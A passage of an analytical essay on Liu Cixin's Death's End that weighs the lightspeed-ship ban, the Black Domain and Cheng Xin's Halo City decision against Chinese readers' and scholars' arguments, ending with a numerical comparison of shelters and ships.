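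Anger at the rich left the plan with few defenders, and fear of exposure then led to the ban. Liu describes the anger first, then the discovery of the trails, then the ban. Fandom and Moegirlpedia also place the discovery directly before the ban, and Fandom calls the ships "already unpopular" by then.

Exposure was a weaker reason than it sounded, because the broadcast had already given away the Solar System's position. A trail would reveal only that humanity could now travel at lightspeed. That might well bring the strike forward, since Singer, the alien who sends the foil, attributes the quick attack on Trisolaris to signs of advanced technology. But he targets the Solar System for other reasons: it has been in contact with Trisolaris, makes no effort to hide and might expand.

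Reiss and Feng consider the danger of collisions to the ships. A ship whose clocks run 10,000 times slow would hit a stationary 100 kg object with about 10²³ joules, comparable to the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. An enemy who knew its route could leave an object in its path. The ship could hardly swerve, because at Reiss and Feng's acceleration limit it can move sideways by less than 50,000 km in a year of outside time. But its light would arrive only about 0.15 seconds before the ship, so the enemy would have to predict its path well in advance. Reiss and Feng therefore recommend an unpredictable course. They add that an enemy could still scatter objects widely, which gives fast-moving civilizations a reason to hide.

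Liu's trails would not entirely defeat this tactic. A trail shows where a ship has been, and no light from it can overtake a ship travelling at lightspeed. A straight trail does suggest a destination, so the crew would be wise to change direction. Changing direction would not help the people left at home, whom the ban was meant to protect, because the trail would still begin near the Solar System.

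### How the ban removed both plans

The ban left the Black Domain Plan legal, but nobody understood that lightspeed ships were the way to carry it out. According to Fandom, remnants of Wade's outlawed company were continuing his research at a secret base on Mercury when they discovered, after year 46 of the Bunker Era, that light travels more slowly inside a lightspeed ship's trail. The government, which had been quietly tolerating them, then gave them its full support.

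During the destruction of the Solar System, Luo Ji tells Cheng Xin that if many lightspeed ships had left, their trails could have produced a black domain, even if no one had intended it. In SuperSummary's account of the scene, he doesn't specify how many ships it would have taken.

A rough estimate of the number of ships needed assumes that they leave in all directions and that each trail spreads to a radius *w*. Covering a sphere of radius *R* around the Sun then takes at least 4*R*²/*w*² trails. If *R* is 50 times Earth's distance from the Sun and *w* is 5 times that distance, at least 400 ships are needed. If the trails spread only a fifth as far, the minimum rises to 10,000.

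A later episode suggests that far fewer ships might be enough. Five alien ships take off from a planet near Cheng Xin's destination and leave five black lines in which the speed of light is zero. When the lines rupture, a black domain spreads through the whole planetary system and traps her. Human engines left weaker trails, so five human ships might not have been enough.

A few trails would make a civilization look dangerous, because they would show that it could reach other stars, but enough of them would make it look harmless, because nobody could leave any more. The risky period would last from the first launches until the trails merged, so humanity would have needed to build a fleet and send it out quickly. The ships' passengers would have escaped, and the Black Domain would have protected everyone else.

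When humanity outlawed the engines, it gave up both the means of escape and the only workable way to seal the Solar System. The ban also forced research that could have revealed the connection between the two into hiding. According to Fandom, engineers did not finish their first three prototype engines until year 65 of the Bunker Era, more than a century after the ban. A year later, observers detected the alien ship that launched the foil.

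### *Halo*

One of the three engines went into *Halo*, Cheng Xin's ship. She and AA did not know this when they flew it to Pluto, where Luo Ji was looking after a museum of human civilization. They were to scatter artworks in space so that each would be flattened separately and some future visitor might recognize it. Once they were aboard with a load of paintings, Luo Ji told them over the radio that theirs was the only ship in the Solar System with a curvature engine. They wanted to go back for him. He refused and, since he had final authority over the ship, ordered it to prepare for lightspeed.

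Cheng Xin chose the star DX3906, which Yun Tianming had bought for her centuries earlier, before his brain was sent into space. *Halo* saved two people, Cheng Xin and AA, from the collapse of the Solar System and reached the star 286 years later. There they learned that the crews of *Blue Space* and *Gravity* had descendants on other worlds.

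## What Chinese readers and scholars argue about the choice

The most disputed decision about the three plans is Cheng Xin's order to Thomas Wade to surrender in year 11 of the Bunker Era. Wade's company was illegally developing lightspeed flight at Halo City (星环城), a space city, and he was ready to fight for the research, but he obeyed her.

Cheng Xin could give that order because of a bargain she had made with Wade about sixty years earlier, when both volunteered for the test of the bunkers. Wade had served a prison sentence for trying to murder her to stop her becoming Swordholder. According to Moegirlpedia, he told her that she still wanted lightspeed ships but had neither the ability nor the strength of mind to build them, and he asked for her company, the Halo Group. She agreed on the condition that if the work ever put human lives at risk, he would wake her from hibernation and let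 her make the final decision.

Under Wade the company took a large part in the Bunker Project and spent much of the profit on lightspeed research. It announced the research in year 5 of the Bunker Era. The Federation, which governed the space cities, decided to shut the work down, and Halo City declared independence. (Zhang names the United Nations instead of the Federation.) Wade sent a physicist to fetch Cheng Xin when she woke, and the Federation hoped she would change Wade's mind.

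In a sealed room, Wade cut off a few of Cheng Xin's hairs and had a machine move them by curvature propulsion. He explained that his scientists had so far worked on theory and had gone public because they now needed room to experiment. He also showed her the city's defence force, whose antimatter bullets could destroy other space cities.

Wade's justification was survival. In his best-known line, he says that people who lose their human nature lose much, but "if we lose our bestial nature, we lose everything." Cheng Xin replied that she chose human nature and told him to disarm. Bullets that could destroy a city were the kind of danger their bargain covered. She did not expect him to listen, but he kept his promise.

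The public tolerated Halo City at first, but opinion turned a week later, when the Federation displayed the captured bullets. The Federation outlawed the company, confiscated its assets, arrested more than three hundred people and executed Wade. Cheng Xin visited him one last time before the execution and brought three cigars.

### The case against Cheng Xin

Many Chinese readers blame Cheng Xin for the surrender as well as for her failure as Swordholder. Moegirlpedia's openly hostile article on her accuses her of satisfying her conscience without thinking through the consequences whenever humanity's fate was in her hands. It traces the habit to her adoptive mother, who found her as a baby on a park bench and kept her, losing a boyfriend over it. This is a strange example of disastrous kindness, because the mother later married a loving man and the three of them were happy.

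The argument from the dates is stronger. Remnants of Wade's company finished the first three lightspeed engines in year 65, and the foil struck in year 67. If the surrender delayed the work by only ten years, then without it the engines would have been ready by about year 55, leaving twelve years to build ships instead of two.

That assumes the work would have continued if Cheng Xin had let Wade fight. Halo City faced the Federation's fleet alone, and a battle could have killed the scientists who later finished the engines. Wade might have won without a battle, since the Trisolarans had found his threats completely credible and the Federation might have too. But then he would have had to hold millions of people hostage for years, perhaps decades, while his engineers finished their work.

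Wade's admirers also have to explain why he gave in. Cheng Xin had no soldiers at Halo City and could stop him only because he had promised to obey her. His own rule about bestial nature implied that he should break that promise. If the surrender doomed the Solar System, his honesty contributed as much as her compassion did.

Liu has criticized Cheng Xin harshly. In remarks that Zhang quotes secondhand, he says she thinks she is unselfish and her principles are universal, but she cares about having a clear conscience and not about where those principles lead. He says truly selfless people would consider "humanity as a whole", and he thinks one's conscience is harder to give up than one's life.

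Liu's work gives particular weight to "humanity as a whole." Chen Fangqi and Zhang Yanquan (2023), in *刘慈欣科幻小说中种族形象的意义与价值*, a study of how he portrays whole species, trace the idea to one of his essays. Literary fiction usually builds individual characters, but science fiction can make an entire species the character, with its survival at stake. If humanity is the character, Cheng Xin represents one of its bad impulses, though the same impulse kept the residents of a nearby space city alive.

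Liu's criticism fits the Swordholder episode better than Halo City. At Halo City, Cheng Xin was weighing consequences, comparing a probable massacre in the near future with an uncertain benefit in the distant future. She had also done more for lightspeed flight than almost anyone by giving Wade her company when the law already forbade the research.

Cheng Xin's next decision is harder to defend. The public worshipped her, and she could have used that influence to campaign for legal, supervised research. Instead, she toured Earth with AA and booked two hundred years of hibernation, partly to escape the worship. Their contract did at least provide for waking them if a strike came.

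Some of the anger at Cheng Xin has little to do with what she does in the novel. At the end of the story, she leaves a five-kilogram ecosphere in a small artificial universe, despite an appeal to return all such matter to the main universe. Readers joke that those five kilograms will stop the universe from being reborn. A letter circulated for years in which Liu supposedly confirmed that he had intended this ending. According to Moegirlpedia, Liu has said the letter is fake.

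### The debate on Zhihu

Zhang describes a popular 2020 thread on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, about why humanity chose Cheng Xin as Swordholder. One answer, from the official account of the Communist Youth League, received more than 80,000 votes. The thread is about deterrence, and Zhang does not report a comparable one about the bunkers, the Black Domain or the lightspeed ships, so the votes don't measure which plan readers prefer.

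The most popular answers in the thread compare Earth to China and Trisolaris to the United States. Their writers liken Luo Ji's deterrence to Mao Zedong's thinking on nuclear weapons and blame Cheng Xin's election on Trisolaran cultural influence. Another answer, with more than 15,000 votes, mocks the humans who came to see the Trisolarans as the "conscience of the universe". The moral is that a nation should never take peace for granted and should keep building its military strength.

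That moral is of limited use after the broadcast, when humanity has no known enemy to deter. People by then expected a strike and rebuilt their whole civilization around that expectation, so they were not complacent either.

The "industrial party" (工业党), a loose group of online techno-nationalists, comes closest to arguing for a particular plan. They believe technology decides which nations survive, and they despise anything they consider sentimental. According to Zhang, someone with these views can easily read the trilogy as the story of a species that keeps sabotaging its own survival for the sake of morality and democracy, until a few ruthless people save what they can. On this reading, the ban on lightspeed ships was also sabotage.

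Some writers take the comparison much further. In 2022 a Zhihu columnist with about 100,000 followers compared Norway to the softened humanity of the deterrence years. The columnist likened Norwegian politicians to Cheng Xin and compared Wade to Anders Behring Breivik, the far-right terrorist who committed mass murder there in 2011. An essay on the portal Sohu called Cheng Xin a satire of feminists and LGBTQ+ activists. Zhang expects Liu would find such uses of his books disturbing.

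Even readers who side with Wade at Halo City have no reason to accept these comparisons. Wade lives in a universe where two exposed stars have already exploded, and Norway faced no comparable threat. Changkun Ou's reconstruction of the dark forest theory shows that it holds only under special conditions, though many people online quote it as a self-evident truth about the real world. Some of these conditions are missing on Earth, where countries can inspect one another's weapons and talk within seconds.

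### Morality against survival

Scholars have asked what the story implies about civilization more often than which plan was best. Wang and Li write in *The Survival Theme of the Science Fiction "The Three Body Problem" Trilogy* that relatively few scholars have studied the story in terms of survival.

In *The Clash of Civilizations and the Culture Self-Consciousness*, the legal scholar Chen Qi (2016) treats the third novel as the story of "the last man", told through Cheng Xin. Francis Fukuyama used the phrase for people so prosperous and peaceful that they no longer strive for anything great. In Zhang's summary, the people of Cheng Xin's era believe they have found universal values, and their moralism wipes out human civilization. Chen Qi concludes that today's elites must rethink morality and civilization if a cosmic catastrophe is possible, and must dare to begin a new human history.

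This argument is somewhat convincing about the Swordholder election, but less so about the three plans. Last men would probably not have built the space cities or given up the comforts of the previous age to live in them. The ban on lightspeed ships grew out of anger at the rich and fear of exposure, and neither suggests that people had stopped caring whether they survived.

The objection that made the ships unpopular also applies to Chen Qi's appeal to elites, because the people with the power to set aside ordinary morality in an emergency would probably be among the first to get seats.

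Zhang criticizes Liu's plot for putting humanity, morality, democracy and destruction on one side, and animality, reason, autocracy and survival on the other. The threat never goes away, so decent characters destroy civilization and only ruthless ones can save it. Zhang argues that this leaves no room for politics, meaning people finding other ways to act, but does not accuse Liu of endorsing totalitarianism. Zhang also objects that Liu codes the two sides by gender. The society that elects Cheng Xin has become "feminized", and Liu blames compassion for its ruin.

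Liu imagines something different in an earlier story, "The Village Teacher", where an ordinary act of devotion saves everyone. An alien civilization is about to wipe out Earth and tests randomly chosen inhabitants to decide whether to spare it. The children chosen pass because their dying, desperately poor teacher made them memorize Newton's laws.

Liu put the dilemma more bluntly at a public event in 2007. He asked the historian Jiang Xiaoyuan to imagine that they and the woman chairing the discussion were the last people alive, and that the two men could survive only by eating her. Jiang said he would refuse. Liu called this irresponsible, arguing that humanity could be reborn only if someone chose inhumanity now. The example is a poor argument for saving the species, because two men could not have descendants. Zhang adds that the only woman present became part of the dilemma while the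 men got to decide.

A defender of Liu can answer that a novelist may describe a brutal universe without recommending brutality, which Zhang concedes. A more interesting reply comes from the plot, in which a law, not nature, created the choice between humanity and survival at Halo City. The government later tolerated the same research in secret and finally supported it. If the Federation had licensed and supervised Wade's work in year 5, he would not have needed antimatter bullets, and Cheng Xin would have had nothing to forbid.

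This partly supports Zhang, since the choice was a false one. But Liu supplied the evidence for this himself, and readers who take Wade's slogan as the book's lesson have to overlook it.

### The ethics of leaving

In *Leaving Gaia behind*, Kaminski (2021) compares the trilogy with Neal Stephenson's *Seveneves*, an American novel in which the Moon breaks up and humanity has two years to move a few people into orbit. In his view, both novelists favour escape even when most people have to stay behind.

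Kaminski connects this with the philosopher Philippa Foot's work on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that people may sometimes accept a harm they foresee even though it would be wrong to aim at it. Foot's example is the driver of a runaway trolley who can stay on a track with five people or turn onto one with a single person. Turning is permissible because the driver isn't trying to kill anybody. In the same way, the builders of an escape ship don't intend the deaths of those they leave behind. When everyone would otherwise die, Kaminski writes, "the principal question is not who survives, but whether someone survives at all."

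The argument holds only if everyone was about to die. The planners of the Bunker Project did not believe this, and the shelters might have saved almost everyone from a photoid. A trolley driver who believed that a third track was clear would be wrong to ignore it. Kaminski calls space migration the only realistic hope humanity ever had, but people in the novel could not have known this, and the claim leaves out the Black Domain, which the engines needed for migration could also have produced.

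Choosing who got to escape would have been ugly in any case. In one scene of *Death's End*, a ship has three seats left for a group of waiting children. One woman cannot bring herself to choose, so her companion asks three questions and offers the seats to whoever answers correctly first. A lottery would be fairer, and in *Seveneves* each community draws lots to pick a boy and a girl, but a well-informed character there expects the selection to become competitive, perhaps brutally so.

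The other objection is that the people who escape may lose whatever made them worth saving. The crew of *Bronze Age* resorted to cannibalism, and at the trial after their return a commander said that "it takes only five minutes to reach totalitarianism" when humans are lost in space. Another speech from the trial compares them to the first fish that climbed onto land and ceased to be fish. Kaminski thinks Liu and Stephenson both present such a change as necessary for survival, and he admits that sceptics might find the resulting humanity hardly worth preserving.

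This fear was reasonable for slow ships, but much less so for fast ones. The fleeing warships turned on each other because they had an extremely long voyage ahead and too few supplies for everyone. Cheng Xin's lightspeed voyage lasted 52 hours for those aboard. Passengers would still need food and a habitable planet on arrival, but they would not have to attack another ship to get there.

The novel also shows what became of some who left. By the time Cheng Xin reaches her star, the descendants of the crews of *Blue Space* and *Gravity* live on four worlds and keep the old ships in museums. Guan Yifan, a scientist from *Gravity*, is waiting for her and AA and invites them to join his people. He is friendly and does not behave like someone who has stopped being human, though one man is limited evidence about the people of four worlds.

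Other readers doubt that survival should settle the matter. An undated essay on the Chinese review site Douban, *#重读科幻 谈谈《与拉玛相会》中的反人类中心主义*, contrasts the trilogy with Arthur C. Clarke's *Rendezvous with Rama*. In Clarke's novel, colonists on Mercury fire a nuclear missile at a huge alien vessel in case it proves dangerous. Captain Norton lets one of his crew disarm the missile because he believes that people have to live with their consciences and that survival is not the only point of life. The vessel then leaves without harming anyone, though Norton's decision would look very different if it had been carrying a two-dimensional foil.

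### Shelters and ships in numbers

Some of these disagreements are about aims and others are about facts, and an example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a billion people can build either shelters or lightspeed ships. The shelters would save 900 million people if the strike is a photoid, but nobody if it is any other weapon. The ships would save one million people whatever the weapon.

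If *p* is the probability of a photoid, the shelters save 900*p* million people on average, which is more than one million whenever *p* is above 1/900, or about 0.11 per cent. Anyone who wants to save as many people as possible on average should therefore build shelters unless a photoid is extremely unlikely. But the shelters leave no survivors with probability 1 − *p*, while in this example the ships always leave some.

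Someone who cares about both aims has to decide how much the survival of humanity is worth in addition to the lives of the survivors. Call this *V*, measured in lives. Ships are the better choice when

(1 − *p*)*V* > (900*p* − 1) million.

| Chance of a photoid | Average number saved by shelters | Chance that shelters leave any survivors | Ships are better if *V* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.45 million | 0.05% | 0 |
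| 10% | 90 million | 10% | 99 million |
| 50% | 450 million | 50% | 898 million |
| 75% | 675 million | 75% | 2.7 billion |
| 90% | 810 million | 90% | 8.1 billion |

At a 90 per cent chance of a photoid, choosing ships means valuing humanity's continuation at eight times the number of people alive in the example. This is defensible because a surviving colony could have many billions of descendants. Liu's demand that people think for humanity as a whole implies a very high *V*. The planners, who objected to saving only a few, set it low or refused to make the trade, and more evidence about alien weapons would not settle this disagreement.

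Other disputes are about facts. The example assumes the ships will be ready in time. If the probability of that is only *r*, the ships are more likely than the shelters to leave survivors only when *r* is greater than *p*, the probability that the shelters leave survivors. In year 11, Wade could move only a few hairs, and the first engines were 54 years away. A reader could share all of Wade's values and still think the bunkers were humanity's better chance.

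The crews of *Blue Space* and *Gravity* also matter, because they had already left. If they had an even chance of founding a lasting colony, independent of what happened at home, building ships would prevent extinction only half as often as the table assumes, and the values of *V* in its last column would double. Nobody in the Solar System could count on those crews, but their departure still weakened the argument that someone must survive.

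The example also assumes that humanity must choose between the two plans, which it did not have to do in the novel. If building the ships as well reduced the number of people the shelters could save by 5 per cent, the two plans together would save about 428 million people on average, given an even chance of a photoid. Shelters alone would save 450 million, but adding the ships would cut the risk of extinction from one in two to zero. Building both is therefore worthwhile for anyone who puts *V* above about 44 million. The Halo Group had done much the same for decades, building bunkers and spending the profits on engines.
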